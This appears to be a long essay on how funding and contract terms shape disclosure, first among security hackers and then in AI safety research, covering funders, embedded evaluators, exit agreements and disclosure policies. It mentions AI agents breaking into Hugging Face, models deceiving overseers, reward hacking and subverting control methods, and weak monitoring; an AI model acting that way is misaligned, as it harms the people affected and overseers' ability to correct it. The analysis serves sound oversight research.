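Miller's career is a problem for the sorting explanation because he doesn't fit a single fixed type. He sold an exploit to a US agency in 2006 and kept it secret, campaigned for vendors to pay for bugs in 2009, and released his car-hacking research in 2013 after a grant from DARPA. His views may have changed in those seven years, but the terms of payment certainly did, and they are enough to explain what he published each time.

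### The forecast of a return underground

*Ethical Hacker*, a research note published in June 2023 by France's Gendarmerie nationale, a police force with military status, forecasts that hackers will gradually go back to working in secret. Georges-Axel Jaloyan, a reserve lieutenant with a doctorate in formal methods for cybersecurity, wrote it before joining Amazon, and the views are his own.

Jaloyan argues that companies and hackers no longer suit each other, because security work has filled with compliance procedures, and standard training and hiring criteria favour conventional candidates over enthusiasts with deep but narrow skills. Jaloyan also asks why anyone would spend six months on a flaw for a $40,000 bounty when other buyers pay ten times as much. Jaloyan predicts that more hackers will refuse non-disclosure agreements and exclusive contracts, and that some will then work for governments,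 directly or through private contractors, while others will turn to crime.

The note's figures give this forecast little support. The note cites a 2016 survey by a US government agency in which half the researchers had considered disclosing a flaw without coordination, out of frustration, but only 4% had done so. This suggests that frustrated researchers mostly kept to the norm. The note also cites a 2023 study in which none of 100 recent Linux flaws had gone through the project's official process. A finder who bypasses the vendor and publishes is returning to full disclosure, which is the opposite of hiding a flaw.

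Prices have since moved as Jaloyan might have expected. *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, by the security company AISLE, puts the current top price for an exploit at $7 million to $9 million, up from $1.5 million in 2016. But exploits also take far longer to build now, so prices could rise even if no more hackers entered the trade. Google's bounty payments nearly doubled between 2021 and 2025, which is hard to reconcile with hackers generally leaving legal work. The forecast would look stronger if experienced finders stopped reporting flaws to vendors and did not publish them either.

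### What the historical evidence cannot settle

Most of the evidence about motives comes from people who agreed to talk. Hackers who became executives are easy to find and have flattering stories to tell about the change. Those who left the field, or sold exploits under contracts that forbade them to mention it, are mostly missing from the evidence. Anonymous interviews help, but researchers still find the people they interview through acquaintances, forums and public profiles.

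Secret sales also make it impossible to measure the effect on publication. Researchers can count published flaws, but nobody knows how many flaws people find. The number of published flaws could rise every year while the published share fell.

There is also no control group, since no comparable community of hackers went through the same years without jobs, bounties or government buyers. Meanwhile, the work became harder. An administrator could test the xterm flaw in an afternoon in 1993, while a modern phone exploit can take more than a year of full-time work. Few people can work that long without pay, so unpaid publication of the hardest findings would probably have declined even if no buyer had wanted secrecy.

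The order-of-events test also has a weakness, because a habit can be older than the written policy that describes it. eEye warned Microsoft before the coalition existed, and other finders surely contacted vendors privately in the 1990s without leaving a record. These early contacts make it less likely that bounties created the vendor-first norm, but they also make the norm's origin harder to find.

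### What is still true of money

The claim that money made researchers care less about publishing fails these checks. Some hackers never favoured publication, some changed their minds after a worm outbreak, and many bounty hunters entered the field after the rules changed.

Money did change what people published when it came with control over publication, whatever they believed about disclosure. An agency that wants to use an exploit must pay the seller to keep it secret, whether the seller is a disillusioned idealist or never cared about disclosure. Michael Lynn and Dan Geer were still willing to speak publicly, but Lynn had to resign to give his talk and Geer lost his job over his report, because their employers had clients and partners to consider.

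Money did not always reduce publication, either. Google paid Project Zero to publish on a deadline, and the government bought Miller's silence but later funded work that he could release. So the source of the money was a poor guide to what became public. The contract terms were a better guide, especially those that set who could block publication of a finding and whether that power ended when the vendor fixed the flaw.

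## Who pays AI safety researchers

AI safety research includes technical work, such as training models to do what people intend, finding out how they work inside and testing what harm they could do. It also includes work on law and policy. The money comes from governments, philanthropic donors, universities and the frontier labs, which are the companies that build the most capable models. The labs are very rich, but published figures are not enough to confirm that they pay for most of this work.

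### Counting the people and the money

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and another 500 on non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The estimate adds up the staff of each organisation in the field, so it depends on which organisations are included. One reader worked at a research centre counted as having 25 people, and thought perhaps a quarter of them studied risks from advanced AI. Another pointed to a large social science literature on AI governance. A list of specialist organisations would probably miss the academics who write it.

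Philanthropy has the best records. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for people seeking grants, lists 11 funders.

| Funder | Where the money comes from | Gave in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook | $400 million | $1 billion | A post by Luke Muehlhauser, long a grantmaker there |
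| Longview Philanthropy | Donors it advises | $60 million | $350 million | Growth in its running total up to June, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | Nothing | $250 million | An estimate from $130 million in grants so far |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss non-profit that also invests for profit | $30 million | $100 million | Its own job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $35 million | $30 million | Middle of its announced range |
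| Six smaller funders | Various | $29 million | $50 million | Mixed, with gaps |

These add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving supplied nearly three-quarters of the 2025 total, and its share may be higher because the bulletin counted only its public grants. But the totals may be too high, because the bulletin counts some money twice when one funder gives through another, and the OpenAI Foundation's figure includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* provides an outside check on one row. It used the websites of the 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025 to sort them by cause, and put AI's share at 86% of about $34 million, or roughly $29 million. The $35 million in the table therefore seems to include some money for other causes.

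Dividing $550 million by 1,100 people gives $500,000 each, not counting any money from labs or governments. The figure is probably this high because the headcount is too low and much of the money goes on other things, such as computing, training programmes and events.

Government spending is harder to add up, but it probably has not overtaken philanthropy. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) concludes that it did so around 2023, but the paper's list of funding must leave out a great deal of philanthropy. The list shows $335 million from all funders between 2024 and June 2026, which is less than Coefficient Giving's public grants in 2025 alone. This is probably because hundreds of private grants are harder to find than a few large public programmes. The largest government entries are $159 million for the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models and funds research, and $74 million for ARIA,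 a British agency that backs high-risk research. Canada, Australia and the US National Science Foundation together add about $76 million.

The UK institute employs its own researchers and pays outsiders. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million grant fund whose partners included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, so some lab money reaches researchers through a government programme. The US testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the much larger National Institute of Standards and Technology, so its spending is hard to separate out.

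Universities publish a lot of safety research, but nobody seems to have added up what they spend on it. Papers rarely acknowledge professors' salaries, and universities also pass on money from governments, donors and companies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted 795 safety and reliability papers from six leading American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, and 383 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The company figure covers only published work, so it doesn't show how much the companies spent.

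AI labs do not routinely publish their safety budgets or say how many of their staff work on safety. They may well spend more than everyone else combined, given what they pay researchers and how much computing power they own. Outside the labs, donors probably fund the largest share of the work, and one foundation supplies most of the donors' money.

### Donors with money in AI

Much of the philanthropic money depends on the value of AI companies. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reported that Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic has since done so. According to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, it has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will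 give away 80% of theirs. Many of its founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that favours AI safety among other causes (*From Carnegie to Claude*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Safety researchers can therefore expect some of this money, though nobody knows how much.

Some established donors have also invested in AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in May 2021, and Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic) also took part. These investors or their foundations supplied more than 85% of the 2025 total in the bulletin. They may since have sold or given away their shares, and Moskovitz was rich long before Anthropic existed. But Coefficient Giving still has AI investments and has promised future equity from them to a malaria charity, according to the Against Malaria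 Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

One risk is that safety budgets could fall if AI companies lose value. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026), who runs Manifund, one of the smaller funders, asked how likely the labs were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter reported that Claude's estimate was 10% and said their own guess would have been higher. Both are guesses rather than forecasts. A similar loss happened in 2022, when the FTX Future Fund, which spent money from a cryptocurrency exchange, gave at least $18.7 million to AI safety and then stopped giving when the exchange collapsed that November. Some recipients had to return grants.

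Little available evidence supports the other risk, that donors who own AI shares will avoid funding research that could hurt the companies. Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI, which would probably reduce the value of any shares he still holds. Donors could influence research in subtler ways than refusing to fund it, but nobody has compared what donors with and without AI investments choose to fund.

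### What researchers receive

Lab staff get salaries and usually company shares, so a safety researcher may lose money if their warning delays a product. Some people think that staff who assess their employer's risks should sell their shares or take more of their pay in cash. Others reply that worse pay would push good researchers towards making models more powerful, and that employees can give their shares away. Lab pay also affects groups that take no lab money. Beth Barnes, the founder of the evaluation group METR, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR has to compete with the labs for staff.

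Labs also pay people they do not employ. Anthropic's Fellows Program, announced in late 2024, gives outsiders a stipend, computing resources and mentors from Anthropic's staff for several months of safety research. Fellows can build a reputation through this work, much as hackers once did by publishing flaws, but a potential employer oversees it.

Grants usually leave the recipient free to do the research, though the funder has already chosen what to support. *AI safety funder bulletin* says that Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research rather than from applications. One funder's view of what matters can therefore influence much of the field outside the labs. Redwood Research, which studies how to stay safe when a model might be working against its users, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan reported that Redwood was one of two groups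 OpenAI called in after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

Free computing is worth money, but researchers can use it only in limited ways. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the lab's model-training service, to support safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The lab suggested topics but invited others.

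Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026), in *Open Science, Closed Models*, tested whether vendor credits influence which models scientists use. They had language models classify how 104,226 papers from 2018 to 2025 used AI models and extract each paper's funders from its acknowledgements. They then compared papers within the same field and year. About 82% of papers with no identified funding or industry involvement used or cited an open-weight model. Papers that acknowledged vendor credits were 3.8 percentage points less likely to do so, while papers that acknowledged donated hardware or supercomputer time were 1.1 points more likely. Credits made no detectable difference to whether researchers used or modified a model at all.

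The gap may exist because donated chips can run any model, while credits work only on the vendor's platform. But only 940 papers acknowledged credits, and adjusting for model size removed about half the gap. Among papers with full information on the authors' countries, the gap shrank to 1.1 points and could have been due to chance. The study also covers science in general, so it is only weak evidence about safety research.

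Labs also hire outside groups to test their models. These groups judge a client's product, as the security consultancy @stake did with Microsoft.

### How evaluators limit their dependence

METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and Barnes wrote that it had taken no payment from labs for running evaluations. METR states in *Why donate?* that it also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier labs. Its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

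METR gives up more money under this policy as Anthropic's staff become richer, because they are some of the people most likely to support its work. The policy applies to labs' employees, but METR still accepts grants from Schmidt Sciences and through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose donors invested in Anthropic in 2021. METR also says it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, for evaluations, research and engineering. A lab that disliked a report could not cut METR's salaries, but it could stop giving METR access to its models.

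Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people who use them, says in *Our norms* that it generally asks the organisations it evaluates to pay market rates. It argues that a working market for evaluations needs evaluators who earn a fair price. It refuses payment that depends on the result and takes no other grants or investments from the organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in an organisation must stay out of that organisation's evaluation.

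Apollo's rules address the most obvious conflict of interest, extra pay for favorable findings, but they cannot stop a lab from hiring a more agreeable evaluator next time. Bounty hunters had a similar worry about platforms that mediated disputes with vendors while depending on vendors for income. In *Apollo Research is becoming a PBC* (2026), Apollo announced that it would leave the charity that hosted it and become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. It is also setting up a separate team to sell safety products, beginning with software that monitors AI agents. If a lab bought that software, Apollo would have another commercial reason to keep the lab happy.

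Other groups rely on having several donors or on disclosure. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, linked its independence to a "diverse funding base" when it announced more than $30 million from several funders. Having several donors protects a group from the displeasure of any one of them, but the protection is weaker if all their fortunes depend on AI. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists grants and paid work, including a 2026 evaluation of a mathematics system for Google DeepMind, though it may leave out work worth less than $30,000. Readers who check the list can judge possible conflicts for themselves.

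### Studies of industry money and research topics

Company funding is associated with more favourable results in other fields. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites an analysis of nutrition research in which studies with full industry funding were seven times as likely to reach favourable conclusions as studies with none. In AI, unlike nutrition, companies also control much of the evidence. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that the data needed to study a technology's effects often belong to the companies that regulation would affect.

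The study closest to AI safety is by Strauss and colleagues, who used a language model to sort their 1,178 safety and reliability papers by topic. Companies increasingly worked on training models to behave and testing them before release, while only academics still gave attention to ethics and bias. By searching titles and abstracts, Strauss and colleagues found that 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes problems in everyday use, such as misinformation, medical advice and persuasion.

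Academics did little better, at 6%. If commercial interests were the main reason for the neglect, university researchers should have covered these topics much more often. They may lack data that the companies hold, or they may follow the companies' lead, since papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each drew far more citations than those of any of the six universities. The study grouped authors by employer, so its results do not distinguish academics who took company money from those who did not. It also left out the non-profits that do much of the testing, and it could not include research that companies never published.

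*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) examined the funders named in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies funded 0.6% of the papers in 1998, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, papers with company funding averaged 304 citations, compared with 171 for papers with other funding and 49 for papers with none. Company-funded papers also cited a slightly narrower range of fields, with 77% of their citations going to the ten most popular fields, compared with 72% for unfunded papers.

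The difference in range is small, and the citation gap is weak evidence of whether money improved or distorted the work. Companies may choose researchers who were already successful, and company papers often introduce tools that other researchers then have to cite. Funding type also explains only about 2% of the variance. The study treats its correlation of 0.133 as 13.3% of the variance, but the correlation has to be squared. The acknowledgements leave out undeclared support, and the data end before most of the growth in AI safety.

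Undeclared support can be extensive, as it is in social media research. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 articles in leading journals and searched public records for each author's past funding, jobs and joint papers with Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. They found recent ties that the journals' rules would cover in 49% of the articles, but readers could identify a tie from only 20% of them. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had such ties.

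The ties were unusually common in research on why people share false information, and scarce in research on how the platforms themselves work. This fits the suspicion that companies prefer studies of users' behaviour to studies of their products. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge they cannot show that money moved anyone from one topic to the other. Companies could equally have backed people who were already studying users. The same problem makes it hard to explain why hackers' norms changed. Nobody has run the same search on AI safety papers, so the share with hidden ties could be higher or lower than 49%.

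AI has had at least one similar lapse. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a prominent paper on AI regulation did not disclose the company affiliations of five of its 17 authors. The five included a vice president at Meta and founders of several AI firms. A policymaker who knew this might have read the paper's advice differently.

Researchers disagree about how to respond. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), interviewees worried about the neutrality of company research but wanted the companies' data and talent. One, a policy manager at a non-profit, funded university fellowships because universities offered ethical oversight and neutrality. Another thought the AI safety community was prejudiced against academic work.

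### OpenAI's exit agreements

Studies of research topics cannot detect what former employees have agreed not to say. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements that banned them from ever criticising the company and from mentioning the ban. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose shares they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, left that spring because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly as its systems approached human ability. He refused to sign OpenAI's terms, and later told the New York Times that his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he and his family owned. @stake could fire Dan Geer but could not take back pay he had already received, whereas OpenAI's terms also put past earnings at risk.

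Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 18 May that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would not do so. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents from 2023 that had his signature and gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' shares. The signature shows that these powers had formal approval, but not that he knew about them, since a chief executive may sign papers without reading every clause.

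Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares. It removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released people from existing bans, except where the company had also promised not to criticise them. OpenAI said it had never taken back any shares. That may well be true, but the threat could still have kept people quiet, and there would be no record of anyone who stayed silent to protect their shares.

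In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked labs to stop using agreements that ban staff from criticizing the company over risks, to set up anonymous ways to report concerns, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from reporting to the government. That month Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included similar bans on criticism, and said it would not enforce them.

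OpenAI changed its terms because of publicity and could have changed them back. Kokotajlo could refuse only because he was willing to give up most of his wealth, which few employees could afford to do.

### California's protection for whistleblowers

California now limits such contracts. State law already protected employees who reported illegal acts, but much of what worries safety researchers is legal. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models from using a rule or contract to stop certain employees from reporting a serious danger, and from punishing them for reporting it.

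The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate or correct the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

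In court, the employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. These rules matter because, as Geer's dismissal showed, an employer can give several reasons for dismissing someone, and an outsider can rarely tell which was the real one.

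The law does not protect an employee who takes a concern to a journalist or publishes it online, so it does not cover most of what Kokotajlo wanted to be free to do. A lab can also still ask departing staff not to criticise it publicly. The law may not protect engineers outside the safety teams either. Fellows, grant recipients and outside evaluators are usually not the lab's employees, so if they learn of a danger, what they may say depends largely on the agreements they signed to get money or access.

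## What AI safety researchers may publish, and who can stop them

California's law lets some lab employees report a danger to the authorities, but it gives them no right to publish their research. Labs set most of the rules on publication through employment contracts, access agreements and terms of service, and the people with the most access to a model usually need the most permission to write about it.

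### Lab staff

Labs have disclosed little about how they decide which papers their staff may publish, and most of what outsiders know concerns Google. In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before working on "sensitive topics", such as face analysis. In at least three cases, Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light.

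Earlier that month Google had parted with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, over a paper on the risks of large language models. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google staff from it. She set conditions for staying, and Google replied that it accepted her resignation. She said she had been fired. Google said the paper had been submitted too late for the usual two-week review and overlooked relevant research. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Google would have raised the same objections to a more flattering paper, just as they cannot easily judge @stake's reasons for dismissing Dan Geer.

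By 2025 competition had become a reason to delay publishing AI research. That April the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers and was holding back "strategic" ones on generative AI for six months. The newspaper's sources said the company had also stopped a paper on vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation. A person close to DeepMind denied that the company blocked such papers, and said it published them after giving the other company time to fix the flaws.

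If the first account is right, two parts of the same corporate group followed different rules. Project Zero publishes rivals' flaws on a fixed date, but a paper that needs approval has no set publication date, and nobody outside the company notices if it never appears.

Anthropic publishes redacted versions of some documents that its staff first write for internal use. One is its *Risk Report* (August 2026), which has a section on what the company redacts. Readers normally cannot judge such cuts, but METR, a non-profit evaluation group, had read the internal version of this report.

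### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic argued in the report that, as of July 2026, its models posed little risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. It based this on three claims: that its models were unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", that it was very unlikely to have missed severe and widespread misalignment, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment it knew about.

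Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they attributed that level mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement therefore gives little assurance about the next model, which will probably be more capable.

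The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. These led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could tell readers this, but readers could not examine the examples themselves. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the omission, since an example of failed monitoring might help somebody evade it. But a company also has an interest in withholding examples that make it look careless, and readers of the public version cannot tell which motive was behind the omission.

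METR had little formal protection when it wrote this review. Anthropic could redact any part of it or veto it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments, none of them to the conclusions. The review is blunt, which suggests that the possibility of a veto did not soften it much, but readers cannot know what the reviewers left out. The reviewers also had limited access, working only from the internal report, and they described their review as "relatively lightweight".

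METR had reviewed Anthropic critically before. In March, METR (2026) read the full version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 and judged the redactions by four criteria, including how much Anthropic had removed and whether METR agreed with the stated reasons. In May, METR (2026) wrote that another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey about the use of Anthropic's models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

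### Better terms and more redactions

Anthropic announced new terms on 15 October, five days before the misalignment review came out. Under them, METR's team became embedded evaluators, outside assessors with staff-like access inside a lab. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees received company equipment and desks, and could use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require redactions in categories set beforehand, and Anthropic decides whether information falls into one of them.

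According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic has compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, but METR is there by invitation, while a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave.

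METR also restricts itself by sorting non-public information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). Only the researchers directly involved are allowed to know which company made an unreleased model, and they discuss it using codenames. This makes leaks less likely, but the public may not know that a test is under way.

METR published its first assessment with the deeper access on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the evaluators were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and together worked the hours of roughly two and a half full-time employees. They held about 15 interviews with its staff and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and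 October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. They guessed that perhaps 80% of the recent speed-up was due to AI.

METR could publish its conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had obtained the right to tell readers that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even so, it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

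Anthropic therefore removed nothing from the October review, which it could have vetoed, but removed a great deal from the November review, which it could not veto. This is probably mostly because the reviews covered different subjects. The October reviewers had seen one document, while the November team had seen data on computing power and research methods, which a competitor would like to have. An evaluator with better access learns more that the lab wants to keep secret. Even "narrow" categories can cover much of the evidence on how fast a lab is improving its models if they include computing power and training methods.

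METR's disagreements with Anthropic remained visible despite the redactions. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company redacting to protect its image would have wanted to remove that conclusion first. Outsiders still cannot check how METR reached it.

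Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, anticipated this problem in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that outside auditors cannot yet verify a lab's safety in the way that "auditing" implies, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control. An auditor can apply settled methods in private and publish a result, but without such methods, other researchers need to see the evidence in order to argue about what it means. METR's November assessment supports this view. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

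Full transparency could also increase the danger that the assessment was meant to measure, if details of Anthropic's research methods did speed up its competitors. Labs could reduce this conflict between transparency and safety by showing redacted evidence to several evaluators who are independent of each other, so that readers could compare their judgements.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, which it released in 2023. For GPT-5, these groups examined, among other things, whether the model could deceive its overseers or help with cyberattacks. OpenAI has published some of their results itself. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, OpenAI said it reported outside assessors' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". A system card is a document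 that a lab issues with a new model, and the lab decides what goes into it.

In September 2026, after Anthropic had promised to embed evaluators, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give them employee-level access. Later that month, OpenAI published principles for its assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle was to allow time to fix problems before findings are published.

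On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire studies how they work inside. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the protocols cover on-site work, conversations with staff, disputes, conflicts of interest and "responsible disclosure periods". The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

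| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Within a scope agreed for each assessor |
| Can the lab veto a report? | No | No, the assessors publish independently |
| Can the lab redact? | Yes, in preset categories that it interprets | Yes, confidential information |
| What the evaluator may say about its limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work |

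Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the task was meant to achieve. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the methods used to control them or their successors. They will look at training, testing and OpenAI's internal use of its models. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its limits, which it calls "meta-transparency", as essential to the agreement.

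In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several safety researchers said that the programme fell far short of OpenAI's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, made the same complaint but praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators. That may be correct, since the accord appears to have committed OpenAI to less than Altman had promised.

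A fixed scope also limits what becomes public, because assessors cannot report on systems they never see. A researcher assigned to alignment tests may have no chance to notice a problem with security or with an executive's decision. Bug bounty hunters face the same limit, though some can also test a product on their own machines.

Software vendors ask researchers to delay publication because attackers could use a flaw before users install the fix. The same reason applies if an assessor finds a way past a safeguard that OpenAI's customers rely on. It is much weaker if Transluce finds that one of OpenAI's tests fails to detect deception, because a stranger could do little with that knowledge and the delay would mainly give OpenAI time to prepare an answer. An assessor can refuse a request for delay, but may find it hard to do so if it hopes to be invited back.

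Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced another set of evaluators from the consultancy Accenture, acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what information evaluators should have or how they should report their findings. Each agreement therefore depends on what the evaluator could negotiate with the lab. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators' access, funding and independence.

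### Outsiders with an ordinary account

Most people who test AI models have no agreement with the lab beyond its terms of service. These usually forbid attempts to get round a model's safeguards, which safety testers often need to do. Michael Lynn could take apart a Cisco router on a desk, but ChatGPT and Claude run on the companies' own computers, so a lab that objects can stop the research by closing the tester's account.

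In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that rules meant to stop misuse also deterred good-faith research, because testers feared lawsuits and suspended accounts. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The paper asked labs to promise researchers two protections. A legal safe harbour would protect them from lawsuits if they followed the rules for disclosing what they found. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts, for example by letting universities or another trusted body vouch for them, or by giving suspended researchers reasons and a way to appeal.

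The second promise is harder to keep because a researcher and a criminal may type the same request, and the lab's filters check only the request. Vouching solves this for people at universities but could exclude amateurs, who have found many of the flaws in ordinary software. The legal promise is easier for a lab to keep, and it matters because the Justice Department's 2022 policy does not stop a company from suing.

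Some labs invite outside reports through bug bounties or disclosure policies. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) collected the policies of 264 companies that build AI products, using company lists from the market research firm Gartner. Of these companies, 96 (36%) had no way to report a flaw, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. Forty-six explained which AI reports they would accept, 115 accepted reports but did not mention AI, and 103 rejected AI reports or had no reporting channel.

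The policies were much more welcoming to attacks on a company's property than to bad behaviour by its model.

| Type of problem | How often policies that address it accept reports |
|---|---|
| Model extraction, or copying a model by sending it many queries | 90% |
| Adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a model err | 80% |
| Prompt injection, instructions hidden in material that a model reads | 71% |
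| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaking, or getting a model to ignore its safety training | 27% |
| Hallucination, or invented facts | 17% |

AI safety researchers and the public both care a good deal about the lower half of this list. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents linked to companies in their sample. They found that most public incidents concerned harmful or false content, while vendors and academics concentrated on technical attacks. They also found that vendors tended to address AI flaws in their policies only after academic research and real incidents drew attention to them.

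A company may have practical reasons to exclude jailbreaks. There are a great many, and training a model to resist one may not stop the next, so it is unclear what a fix would be. This also weakens the usual bargain in coordinated disclosure, because the finder may have no fix to wait for. Piao and colleagues cite Boucher and colleagues, who told several companies that a single invisible character could disrupt their language systems. They received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time. If they had promised to wait for a fix, the public might not have heard about the problem.

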